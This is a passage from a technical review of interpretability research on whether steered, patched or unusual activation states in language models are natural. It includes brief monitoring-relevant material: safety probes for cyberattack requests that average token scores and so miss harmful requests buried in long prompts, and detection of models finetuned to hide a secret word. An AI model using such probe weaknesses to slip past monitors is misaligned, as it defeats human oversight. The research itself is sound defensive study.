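where $f(x)$ is the feature's activation and $\lambda$ is the weight given to fluency. Suppose an ordinary sentence has an average log-probability of −3 per token and a garbled string has −12. The garbled string wins only if it raises the feature's activation by more than $9\lambda$. So $\lambda$ controls how far the search may go into the improbable part of the learned distribution. If the search pushes $f$ above every value recorded on ordinary text, it has found a state that is extreme in at least one respect.

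Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied garbled prompts optimised to imitate natural ones. Given the optimised prompt, the model had to assign similar probabilities to the continuations it had written after the natural one. For a sentence about a boy playing in the grass, one optimised prompt began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". For the two models whose training data they could check, the optimised prompts used rarer tokens than the natural ones.

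At each layer, a linear classifier using only a few coordinates of the last token's state could distinguish the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy. Melamed and colleagues also converted intermediate states into provisional predictions. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions for the two prompts were similar in early layers, diverged in the middle layers and became similar again near the end.

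But a classifier can separate Python from prose, and neither is off-distribution relative to web text as a whole. The prompts in a pair could also end in different punctuation, which would affect a classifier that reads only the last token's state. The classifier's accuracy was near chance on natural prompts versus randomly generated ones. If those were random strings of tokens, the classifier was detecting something more specific than strangeness. The outputs are also only loosely "similar". Melamed and colleagues kept prompts for which the log-probability of a continuation fell by up to 10 on average. A drop of 10 makes the continuation about 22,000 times less likely, although that loss is spread over all its tokens.

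Prompts that people optimise to get around a model's safeguards are also often rare, machine-made text, so the same cautions apply to their activations.

### What these states reveal

The model computed all of these states itself, so they show how its learned function extends to text it has rarely or never seen. This matters for predicting what the model will do when a user types such text. But these states don't show how the model handles common text. We can learn something about what an "Italian landmarks" feature responds to from a garbled string that strongly activates it, but little about what the feature contributes to an ordinary sentence about the Colosseum.

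An unusual input can also produce an ordinary state. The research group EleutherAI tried to detect adversarial images, which are altered to fool a classifier, by measuring the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's activations. The method achieved an AUROC of around 0.8 on a standard classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on one designed to be robust to such images. By this measure, adversarial images produced ordinary states in the robust network. The experiment was exploratory, though, and a different score did slightly better than chance on that network.

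EleutherAI also found that ordinary-looking prompts can produce unusual states, so the rarity of a text is an unreliable guide to the rarity of the state it produces. It fine-tuned a Mistral model to answer accurately when certain names appeared in a prompt, but to follow an unreliable rule when other names appeared. Mahalanobis distance identified the second kind of prompt with an average AUROC of 0.87, although performance ranged from nearly perfect on some datasets to poor on others.

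### Why different prompts give different states

The argument that no text produces a steered state builds on the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, which says that different prompts almost surely give different final-position states. For prompts $s$ and $s'$, let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final-position state in a network with parameters $\theta$, and define

$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

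The prompts collide if $g(\theta) = 0$. The proof relies on $g$ being real-analytic, which means a power series describes it exactly near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a plane.

To rule out the first possibility, that two prompts collide under every choice of parameters, Nikolaou and colleagues need only one choice that separates them. If the prompts end in different tokens, switching off everything except the embeddings is enough. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can carry information about the first differing token to the last position. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide.

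Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient steps during training can't move a region of parameters with positive volume into the collision set, which has zero volume. There are only finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, so the result covers all of them at once.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, smooth activation functions and a finite number of gradient descent steps of limited size. It covers mini-batch training, but developers usually train language models with variants of gradient descent such as Adam. "Almost surely" refers to the random choice of initial parameters, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its conclusion holds for any particular trained model.

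Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions, meaning no pair produced the same state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two final-position states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. Some of this increase may reflect the growing length of the vectors. They then took the 10 prompts whose states were closest together and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions.

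If different prompts give different states, it should be possible to recover a prompt from its states. The SipIt algorithm does this from left to right. At each position it already knows the earlier tokens, so it tries candidates for the next one until the resulting state matches the observed one. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, including 10 made of random tokens.

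### Why steered states match no prompt

Mishra and colleagues use the same kind of proof but replace one of the two natural states with a steered one. The steered state at position $i$ is

$$\tilde{r}_i = F(\tilde{r}_{<i}, s_i; \theta) + \lambda v$$

where $F$ computes the state from the current token $s_i$ and the earlier, already steered states. Their first theorem covers steering vectors drawn at random. The second covers the usual difference between the averages for two sets of prompts. Such a vector is a finite combination of natural states, so it is also a real-analytic function of the parameters, and the proof again needs just one example in which the steered and natural states differ.

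The steered state can still exactly match another prompt's state at one position if $\lambda v$ equals that prompt's state minus the unsteered state. The third theorem shows that the match almost surely fails at the next position.

The second theorem assumes that the prompts used to build the vector vary in length, and that within each set, no position has the same token in every prompt. Mishra and colleagues say this holds for all practical sets. Taken literally, the assumption fails for chat prompts that all begin with the same marker. This is probably harmless, because the proof needs a much weaker assumption. When the two prompts being compared have the same length but different last tokens, the paper's example fails only if every prompt in one set ends with one of those tokens and every prompt in the other set ends with the other token.

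### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts that matched natural and steered states in three chat models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They steered the models with a refusal-related vector and a persona-related vector, using ten prompts for each. Their search method, SipIt, recovered the prompts from natural states, and the distance between each state and its match was about zero. It failed at the first token on every steered state because even the closest candidate was far from that state.

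This failure is less informative than it sounds. The first position has no earlier context, so the search compares the steered state with only one candidate for each token in the vocabulary. SipIt also searches only for prompts of the same length as the original, which rules out adding text in front.

When Mishra and colleagues took the closest token at each position anyway, they usually recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering. They see this as evidence that steering causes shifts that no other prompt can imitate. But geometry alone could explain it. If $h$ is the original state and $h'$ is another prompt's state, the squared distance from the steered state to $h'$ is

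$$\lVert h + \lambda v - h' \rVert^2 = \lambda^2\lVert v \rVert^2 + \lVert h - h' \rVert^2 + 2\lambda\, v \cdot (h - h')$$

The squared distance from the steered state $h + \lambda v$ back to $h$ is $\lambda^2\lVert v \rVert^2$. If $v$ is nearly orthogonal to the differences between prompts, as often happens in high dimensions, $h$ remains the closest match over a wide range of steering strengths. So we can't tell from this match whether the steered state is unusual relative to natural variation.

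To allow for longer prompts, up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour were placed before the original question. The resulting states were closest to the steered ones when there were no examples. In the Llama model, the distance grew as examples were added, even though the output resembled the steered behaviour more often with 32 or 64 examples. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly. Context length could explain some of the growth, because a long preamble changes the later states whatever it contains. A comparison with an equally long set of unrelated examples would help separate the effect of length from the effect of the examples' content.

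### What exact unreachability leaves open

The reachable states, which Mishra and colleagues call a manifold, are a countable set of separate points. Even a random shift of length $10^{-30}$ almost surely leaves this set, so their conclusion that steering moves states off it does not distinguish steering from a tiny random shift.

There are only countably many reachable states, so they have no volume, but this doesn't determine how large the gaps between them are. Fractions are also countable, so a random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions as close to it as we like.

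Counting possible prompts tells us little about the gaps between the states they produce. The 128,256-token Llama vocabulary allows about $10^{5108}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. By a rough calculation, if their states were spread evenly through a 2,048-dimensional ball, every point in the ball would be within about 0.3% of its radius from one of them. With 10-token prompts, that distance would be about 94% of the radius, so there would be large gaps everywhere. Real states aren't spread evenly, so the actual gaps have to be measured.

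Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still recovers the right prompt if the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the states that different next tokens would produce. Almost surely, no input produces exactly the state with the error, but that state is close enough to the original to identify the text.

### Finite precision

Computers store activation states with limited precision, so "probability zero" doesn't strictly apply to them. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, adding less than about 0.1% of a coordinate's value leaves the coordinate unchanged. If a steering vector were that small in every coordinate, rounding would erase it, and the steered state would be identical to the original, which an input produced.

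Injectivity must also fail for long prompts. A vector with 2,048 coordinates of 16 bits each can take at most $2^{32{,}768}$ values. The Llama vocabulary allows more prompts than that once prompts are longer than about 1,930 tokens, so some of them must share a final-position state, though this doesn't make the collisions easy to find.

Tests with low-precision models found no sign of a problem. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 4 or 8 bits, the smallest distances between final-layer states rose by factors of about 1.5 to 5. Mishra and colleagues got similar results for steered states in a 4-bit Llama model. But rounding the weights differs from coarsely rounding the activations, and their theorem covers neither. Even the searches for exact matches needed some tolerance, because processing several inputs together can slightly change the results. Mishra and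 colleagues therefore counted a state as a match if it was much closer than the next candidate.

Reachability also depends on what counts as an input. The theorems count every token sequence as a prompt, but a tokenizer converts each text into only one standard sequence. The replacement sequences that Tang and colleagues found for glitch tokens are not standard, so a user can't produce them by typing, though a program can feed them to the model. The injectivity theorem implies that the final-position states of these sequences almost surely differ from those of any typed text.

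### Similar behaviour without the same state

A prompt might produce the same behaviour as steering without producing the same state. Mishra and colleagues gave a small Llama model a steered reply and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its activations on the copied text didn't match the steered ones. This shows that two quite different states can lead to the same words, though not that the prompt could have elicited the reply without the text being supplied.

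In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) steered models to prefer a particular animal and had them continue sequences of numbers. They then searched for a text prompt that would make the unsteered model likely to produce the same numbers. Some of the prompts they found named the animal, but the method was much less reliable for steered models than for models given the preference in a prompt. With prompted models, 18 of 20 runs in the main experiment named the animal.

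In about a third of the steering runs, the search tried a prompt that named the animal but didn't select that prompt. Hu and colleagues suggest that a more generic prompt sometimes fits the numbers better, and that prompts may be less expressive than direct changes to a model. Their search compared outputs, so it doesn't show how close the activation states were. But it suggests that text can reproduce some effects of steering, which neither follows from the unreachability theorems nor contradicts them.

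### Reachable and typical states

An activation state can be reachable or unreachable and, in either case, typical or atypical. The table uses ordinary web text as the reference, ignores tiny differences when judging typicality, and assumes exact arithmetic when judging reachability.

| | Typical | Atypical |
|---|---|---|
| **Reachable** | The state for an ordinary sentence about the Colosseum | Probably the states for many glitch tokens |
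| **Unreachable** | The same ordinary state after a random shift of length $10^{-30}$ | The same ordinary state after a random shift of 100 times its own length |

The states that Luo and colleagues generated from pure noise are a harder case. They come from a continuous distribution, so almost surely no input produces them. Their mean and spread were close to those of natural states, but it is still unclear whether each one is typical.

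It is also possible that no input produces a given set of vectors together, even if each vector can be produced separately. A final-position state almost surely identifies its whole prompt, so no single text will produce the final state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower together with the earlier states from a prompt about the Colosseum.

At the steering strengths researchers normally use, the theorems place the resulting state in the bottom row but don't determine its column. A steering vector may be small compared with natural variation, or it may push the state far along a direction in which natural states hardly vary.

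## States taken from different context regimes

Ordinary text can also put a network in states that look unnatural if the reference comes from a different kind of context. A context regime is a class of contexts, such as long conversations or lists of examples, in which a model's activations have a characteristic distribution. In the case described earlier, replies from a different author moved a chat model's average states into a nearly orthogonal subspace. The state for a familiar word may therefore carry information about both the word and the kind of text the model is processing.

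### How small differences accumulate

A single token is usually weak evidence about where a text came from, but the evidence adds up. Suppose a list of numbers comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 100 and a mean of either 300 or 350. The two distributions share about 80% of their probability, so one number hardly distinguishes them. But each number moves the log-odds towards the true source by an average of

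$$\frac{(350-300)^2}{2 \times 100^2} = 0.125 \text{ nats}$$

After 100 numbers, the total evidence about which source produced them averages 12.5 nats, or odds of about 270,000 to 1. A network that tracks the source could therefore end up in clearly different states for two lists whose individual numbers look much the same.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in a small Llama 3.2 model. They gave it comma-separated integers drawn from a normal distribution and limited to 0 to 999. The model has a separate token for each of these integers, so its next-token probabilities form a distribution over numbers that we can compare with the source distribution. The predictions were nearly uniform at first and closely matched the source distribution after about 100 numbers.

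Sarfati and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. The current token is always a comma, so differences in the states between lists must come from the earlier numbers. In one set of lists, the mean ranged from 300 to 700 while the standard deviation stayed at 100. In another, the standard deviation ranged from 20 to 200 while the mean stayed at 500. Each set produced a smooth, strongly curved band of states, and the two bands were roughly at right angles. Sarfati and colleagues call these bands belief manifolds, where a "belief" is the estimate of the source that the model's predictions imply.

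A linear classifier identified which of nine means, spaced 50 apart, had produced a state, with accuracy rising from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last. The states for neighbouring means therefore barely overlapped, although the numbers in the lists overlapped heavily. Position and format can't explain this separation, because the lists had the same layout whatever their mean.

The predictions also had a smooth bell shape after 100 numbers, which is too few to reveal one. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a prior bias towards normal distributions, which would have to come from training. But earlier work suggests that models predict numbers by something like placing a bump on each number they have already processed. Wide enough bumps would add up to a smooth curve even if the model had no bias towards normal distributions.

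### When the source changes

In a second experiment, the model received 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700. The mean of its predictions adjusted quickly, but their standard deviation rose well above 100 and took about 300 tokens to come back down. The activations followed a matching path from one region to the other, through states that gave very uncertain predictions. These intermediate states arose without any editing, but they would probably count as off-distribution if the reference were built only from lists whose distribution stays fixed.

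A statistician who assumed that one unchanging normal distribution had produced the whole list would adapt much more slowly. With $n_1$ numbers before the switch and $n_2$ after it, the statistician's predictions would have approximately

$$\text{mean} = \frac{300n_1 + 700n_2}{n_1+n_2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{100^2 + 400^2\,\frac{n_1 n_2}{(n_1+n_2)^2}}$$

Three hundred numbers after the switch, a model that treated the list as a sample from one fixed source would estimate a mean of about 392 and a standard deviation of about 196. The actual model had essentially settled on 700 and 100, so it was clearly not doing this. It may simply have given recent numbers more weight, without detecting a change. But when the source switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster at later switches, which is harder to explain with a fixed weighting.

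### Straight and curved steering

Because the bands are curved, Sarfati and colleagues could directly test whether steering in a straight line leaves the natural states. Starting from final-layer states for a mean of 300, they tried to raise the mean of the predictions to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. They first steered in a straight line, using the average state for 700 minus the average state for 300, but the predictions were much too spread out when their mean reached 500. They then moved the states along a smooth curve through the average states for the means in between. The predicted mean rose again, but the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

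Directions taken from the linear classifier showed a similar contrast. A single direction from 300 to 700 widened the predictions, while one that changed gradually with the mean kept their spread steady, though only between about 300 and 500. An independent reproduction posted online in 2026 confirmed the advantage of both curved methods.

It isn't obvious that a straight line should fail here. Leaving out terms that don't depend on $x$, which the softmax ignores, the log-probability of $x$ under a normal distribution is

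$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,x - \frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is fixed, the scores change linearly with $\mu$, so averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly the scores for a mean of 500. Apart from normalisation, the network converts final-layer states into scores with a linear map, so states on a straight line could produce exactly normally distributed predictions. The widening must therefore come from the normalisation or from scores that don't quite fit a normal distribution, perhaps for numbers far from the mean, which rarely matter in prediction. The widening shows that straight steering can fail in this model, but a different model could estimate a mean without needing curved steering.

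The curved method also relied on recorded states for the intermediate means. Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that continuous quantities like these means are harder to identify in natural language.

### New relations between familiar words

Context can also change how the states for different words relate to each other. In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk, a list in which each word is a grid neighbour of the one before. After enough steps, the model gave most of its probability to neighbours of the current word. When Park and colleagues averaged each word's recent states and plotted the two main directions of variation, the words appeared in their grid arrangement. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer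 but on opposite sides of the ring in a later one.

Activation states can contain both the structure given in a prompt and a conflicting structure learned in training. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the ordinary weekly cycle still dominated the states. The scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth directions of variation, although the model could use it to make predictions.

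Park and colleagues suggest that this reorganisation allows the model to do the task. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 blog post that reproduced the grid experiment, offers a simpler explanation. Previous-token heads copy information from each token into the next position. Induction heads use it to find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict whatever followed them. In a random walk, the word that followed is always a neighbour of the current word, so copying it is enough to give a valid answer.

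The model's total probability on valid neighbours was about 0.90 after a long walk. Zeroing the outputs of the top 32 induction heads reduced it to about 0.40, and zeroing those of the top 32 previous-token heads reduced it to about 0.30. Removing 32 other heads at random left it at about 0.85. The grid was still visible in the states after the induction heads were removed, but not after the previous-token heads were removed.

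A toy calculation suggests why. Give each word $i$ a random vector $e_i$, then add the average vector of its neighbours $N(i)$:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

Plotting these vectors reproduces the grid, so the grid in the real model could be a by-product of mixing each word with the one before it. This explanation is incomplete, because previous-token heads are active from the start but the grid becomes clear only after many words.

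*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a grid of 16 hidden positions, each of which produced one of four words at random. The context left out certain pairs of words from neighbouring positions. After a long context, Gemma-2-27B still favoured valid neighbours when it reached these unseen pairs, though less strongly than for pairs it had seen. Copying exact word pairs can't explain this result, but an attention head that matches similar words might, because the four words at each position had similar meanings.

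A model may make little use of a grid even when it is clear in the model's states. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models a random walk, then a few examples of a rule such as "move two places down". The models reached only about 40% accuracy on a four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule didn't fully explain the low accuracy. The grid was also less clear in the states for the example words than in those for the walk. Lepori and colleagues describe such information as inert. A researcher can recover the prompt's structure from these states but can't assume that later computation depends on that structure.

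### Reversals during a conversation

Large shifts also occur in more natural text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly studied the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model. They asked yes/no questions with known answers, supplied each possible answer in turn, and recorded the state at "Yes" or "No". A linear classifier then learned a direction that separated true answers from false ones. If $\phi(q,a)$ is its score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the margin over a set of questions is

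$$\sum_q \left[\phi(q, a^{\text{true}}) - \phi(q, a^{\text{false}})\right]$$

A negative margin means that false answers score higher overall, so the direction has reversed.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and showing it two reversed answers was enough to make the margin negative. The classifier might therefore have learned which answer was expected instead of which was true. Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day prompts to its training data and found a direction that worked in both settings. This direction still reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" after a conversation about the model's consciousness, and for questions about chakras after a role play in which the model claimed spiritual powers and eventually called itself a god.

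The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and slight in the 4-billion-parameter model.

### Position, format or an inferred source

These shifts might reflect only a token's position or the layout around it, rather than any estimate of the kind of text, so both position and format need controls. Hosseini and colleagues compared five-word walks near the start of a context with similar walks near the end of a 1,024-token one. They measured the angle between successive steps $h_{t+1}-h_t$ through the residual stream. In the middle layers, the paths were straighter after the long context, by about 0.75 standard deviations. If both groups are roughly normal, they still overlap by about 71%, so this score alone couldn't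 reliably identify which regime a single walk came from. The later walks also had different positions, which could explain the difference.

Lists of examples better separate the effect of position from that of repeated format. In prompts that paired countries with their capitals, paths through the repeated formatting before each answer became steadily straighter as examples accumulated. Paths through the answers showed no such trend, although they also came later in the text with each example. If position alone caused the straightening, it should have affected both. The result fits the explanation that paths straighten where a repeated template makes the next token predictable.

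Format can also change a model's behaviour without much effect on the geometry of its states. In experiments by Lepori and colleagues, models reliably continued a random walk on a grid when the walk was already part of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. The grid was about equally clear in the models' states in both cases.

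The conversation experiments are harder to explain by position or format. Science questions and chakra questions followed the same role play, yet only the chakra questions reversed. In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking, even though position in the text only increased.

In another control, where the model had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a conscious language model, the representations shifted much less than after the conversation about consciousness. A long context on the right subject is therefore not enough to produce the larger shift. The story contexts had fewer turns, though, which might explain some of the difference.

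Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the states depend on the role the model is playing, and don't necessarily reflect a lasting change in what it treats as true. Replaying a conversation written by another model had much the same effect as letting Gemma write its own replies. To predict a text, a model must also infer the role, since a believer in chakras and a sceptic give different answers. But the shift affected only some topics, so it can't be a single label such as "fiction" that applies equally to every question.

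### Probes and SAEs outside their regime

A probe (a classifier trained on activations) can fail in a new regime because the meaning of its direction has changed. With the number lists, for example, a probe trained to distinguish means of 300 and 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further from those values, even though the means in each pair were still 50 apart.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested contrast-consistent search, which finds a truth-like direction without labelled answers by looking for consistent signals on yes/no questions. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly when the context contained no conversation. After a long conversation, these directions often did worse than chance even on general questions, where the supervised method still did well. The states would count as natural under a pooled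 reference that included such conversations, but the probe's labels could still be wrong.

The effect of steering can also reverse between contexts. With an empty context, adding one direction made the model answer "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, adding the same direction made it answer "no" more often to questions about chakras. The direction still worked as intended after the conversation about consciousness, so steering that works in one long context may not work in another.

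A probe can also fail even when the state at each token is unchanged. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks generalised poorly to long prompts. One reason is that some probes average their scores over all tokens. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score +4 each and all the others score −1. The average is +1.5 in a 100-token prompt but about −0.98 in a 10,000-token prompt, so the probe misses the request. Kramár and colleagues improved performance on long prompts with probes that use the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions.

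There is less direct evidence about SAEs. Lampinen and colleagues argue that researchers usually assume an SAE direction keeps the same meaning throughout a text, and that the paper's results cast doubt on this, but they didn't test an SAE. An SAE could reconstruct states from a new regime accurately even if the labels on its directions no longer fitted. The earlier evidence that most SAE directions carry over from a base model to its chat version therefore doesn't settle whether they keep their meaning in a new regime.

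### Finetuning traces on unrelated text

Activation states can also reveal training data on a subject that the prompt never mentions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such traces after finetuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. They ran each model before and after finetuning on the same 10,000 samples of general text. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the middle-layer states:

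$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_x \left[h^{\text{finetuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x)\right]$$

Position and format are the same in both runs, so any difference must come from the changed weights. The finetuned model's states are ordinary for its own activation distribution on general text. They look shifted only because they are compared with the original model's.

The experiments covered 33 finetuned versions of seven models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers had trained them to accept false facts, give harmful advice, hide a secret word or prefer cats. To interpret each average difference, Minder and colleagues inserted it into another prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. At the best position for each model, a grading model judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens to be relevant to the finetuning subject. Adding the difference to the finetuned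 model's activations also made its output resemble the finetuning data. For example, with the difference added, a model trained on false baking facts wrote about a method for baking cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

Minder and colleagues then had an AI agent try to identify the purpose of the finetuning. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases when it had the activation results and up to five prompts to the models, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no activation results. Its more detailed descriptions scored at least 4 out of 5 in 30% of cases with the activation results and 1% without them. Another AI model graded the descriptions, but using different graders made little difference.

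The trace may be a default guess about the source of a text. The first few tokens provide little evidence, so the model's state might lean towards whatever was common in its latest training. In that case, the trace should fade as unrelated text accumulates. It was generally weaker at later positions, but the agent could still extract some information up to 128 tokens into the text.

Minder and colleagues suggest a simpler cause, which fits this persistence better. The finetuning samples all shared a subject, so the model could reduce its training loss by adding a nearly constant bias towards that subject. To test this, they replaced the finetuned model's activation along the trace direction with the original model's. Loss on the finetuning data rose in all three models. Loss on general text fell in two, as we would expect if the bias were overfitting. It rose slightly in the third, but about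 as much as when they made the same replacement along comparison directions.

Adding general text to the finetuning data weakened the trace. One general sample for every ten finetuning samples reduced it substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agent no longer reliably identified the subject. In the smallest Llama model, the added text also made the false facts harder to instil. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no detectable traces.

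## States made by activation patching and ablation

Activation patching combines activations that the network computed in ordinary runs, so only their combination can be off-distribution. Ablation sometimes also uses a replacement value from another run, but it can insert a value that no run has produced.

### From whole vectors to single coordinates

Suppose we save the states from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the prompts had the same number of tokens and we replaced the vectors at every position in one layer, the later layers would repeat the Eiffel Tower run. All the states would be natural, but we would learn nothing more than we would by running the Eiffel Tower prompt. A patch is informative only if it leaves part of the original run in place, but mixing states from two runs can create unnatural combinations.

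The mildest useful patch replaces the whole vector at one position. The new vector is natural compared with single vectors from that layer and position, but the combination of vectors across positions is not, because the earlier positions still hold states for the Colosseum.

A narrower patch replaces one component's output, such as that of an attention head. The residual stream is a sum, so if the component contributes $c$, the new vector is

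$$\hat{h} = h^{\text{trg}} + \left(c^{\text{src}} - c^{\text{trg}}\right)$$

Activation patching inserts an output that the component produced on another prompt, but the resulting vector $\hat{h}$ may still be off-distribution for the residual stream. Suppose two heads write along the same direction, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the second almost cancels the first, so their sum has a standard deviation of 0.1. If we replace the first head's output with its output from an unrelated prompt, the second head still cancels the original output. The standard deviation of the sum rises to about 1.4, or 14 times its usual size.

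*reward-lens* uses a separate reference for each component, so it can't detect this. If the source prompt resembles the reference prompts, the library should flag the patched head no more often than an unpatched one.

Subspace patching, including distributed alignment search (DAS), replaces only part of an activation vector, so the patched vector can combine two parts that each occur on ordinary inputs but never occur together. Researchers disagree about how often such patches produce misleading results.

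The most fine-grained intervention replaces a single coordinate of the activation vector. This usually moves the state much less than replacing the whole vector, but it ignores any relation between that coordinate and the rest. Finlayson and colleagues' shuffled states are the extreme case, ignoring the relations among all the coordinates. The network responds differently to these states, which shows that the relations matter.

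### Why swapping coordinates can leave the manifold

Grant and colleagues prove that coordinate patching can leave almost any shape of manifold. Suppose the natural states form a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. Take $(r, 0)$ as the target and $(0, r)$ as the source:

1. Both points are on the circle, at distance $r$ from the centre.
2. Replacing the target's second coordinate with the source's gives $(r, r)$.
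3. The distance of this point from the centre is $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$, so it is outside the circle by about $0.41r$.

Replacing the first coordinate instead gives $(0, 0)$, the centre of the circle. Patching between the same two natural states can therefore produce a vector that is too long or has zero length.

To generalise this, let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of natural states and $I_i$ the set of values that coordinate $i$ takes anywhere in $\mathcal{M}$. Grant and colleagues show that no patch leaves $\mathcal{M}$ if and only if

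$$\mathcal{M} = I_1 \times I_2 \times \cdots \times I_d$$

If patching a coordinate from one natural state into another never leaves $\mathcal{M}$, then every combination of individually possible values must itself be a natural state. We can build any such combination $(t_1, \dots, t_d)$ by starting with a natural state whose first coordinate is $t_1$, patching in $t_2$ from another natural state, then $t_3$, and so on. Each patch keeps the state in $\mathcal{M}$, so the final state is in $\mathcal{M}$ too.

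If $\mathcal{M}$ is also convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, then each $I_i$ is an interval and $\mathcal{M}$ is a box with sides parallel to the axes. A ball is therefore not closed under patching, and neither is a tilted box. A nonconvex set can be closed under patching without being a box, as the four points $(\pm5, \pm5)$ are. But if natural states occur only at $(-5, -5)$ and $(+5, +5)$, as in the earlier example of two contexts, a patch can produce $(-5, +5)$, which is not one of them.

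The relevant axes are the ones along which the researcher patches. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can learn new axes, which might line up with the sides of a tilted box-shaped region of activations, but rotating the axes can't make a ball-shaped region into a box.

If $\mathcal{M}$ doesn't have this product form, and a randomly chosen pair has a positive probability of giving a patched state outside $\mathcal{M}$, then patching enough random pairs will eventually produce such a state. These states can still be rare and close to $\mathcal{M}$. Suppose the natural states are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, except for a missing triangle at one corner whose two short sides are 0.1 long. A patch between two random natural states lands in the missing corner about 0.44% of the time. After 1,000 patches, there is about a 99% chance that at least one has landed there, but no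 patched state can be more than about 0.07 from the natural set.

The departures can be even harder to notice in high dimensions. Replacing half the coordinates of one random point on a sphere in 2,048 dimensions with those of another almost surely moves it off the sphere. But its distance from the centre typically changes by only about 1%, because the swapped halves have nearly equal lengths. The change is typically much larger on the two-dimensional circle.

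The theorem also doesn't account for probability. The support of a two-dimensional Gaussian is the whole plane, which has the required product form, so no patch can leave it. But if the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.99, most patches produce very improbable pairs. The probabilistic equivalent of a product set is statistical independence. If the coordinates are independent, replacing one with its value from another random state leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

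### How far real interventions move states

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move language models' activations off distribution. The first method adds the difference between two average states to change which attribute a model associates with which entity. The other two are SAE reconstruction and Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace.

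They matched each altered state with a natural state that the intervention was meant to imitate. For the mean-difference method, this was the state at the position whose role the altered state was supposed to take. For an SAE it was the original vector, and for DAS it was a natural vector with the intended values of the task's variables. They then used these matched states to calculate a natural baseline and subtracted it:

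$$\text{excess} = \text{EMD}(\text{natural}, \text{altered}) - \text{EMD}(\text{natural}, \text{matched natural})$$

Matching matters because an intervention changes what the states represent. If half of the natural states represent Paris and all of the altered states do, the two groups will differ even if each altered state is indistinguishable from a natural Paris state.

All three methods moved states away from the natural distribution. The mean-difference method did so even though it changed the model's answers as intended with high accuracy, so accuracy is not a good test of whether a state is natural. The distances are harder to compare between methods because the experiments used different layers and earth mover's distance depends on the vectors' lengths.

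For DAS, some of the departure is avoidable, because many choices of subspace can produce the right answer and some of them keep the states more natural than others. Grant and colleagues therefore added a counterfactual-latent loss, adapted from earlier work by Grant. For each patch, they average natural states that have the variable values the patched state should have. If $h_{\text{CL}}$ is this average, the extra loss is

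$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}})$$

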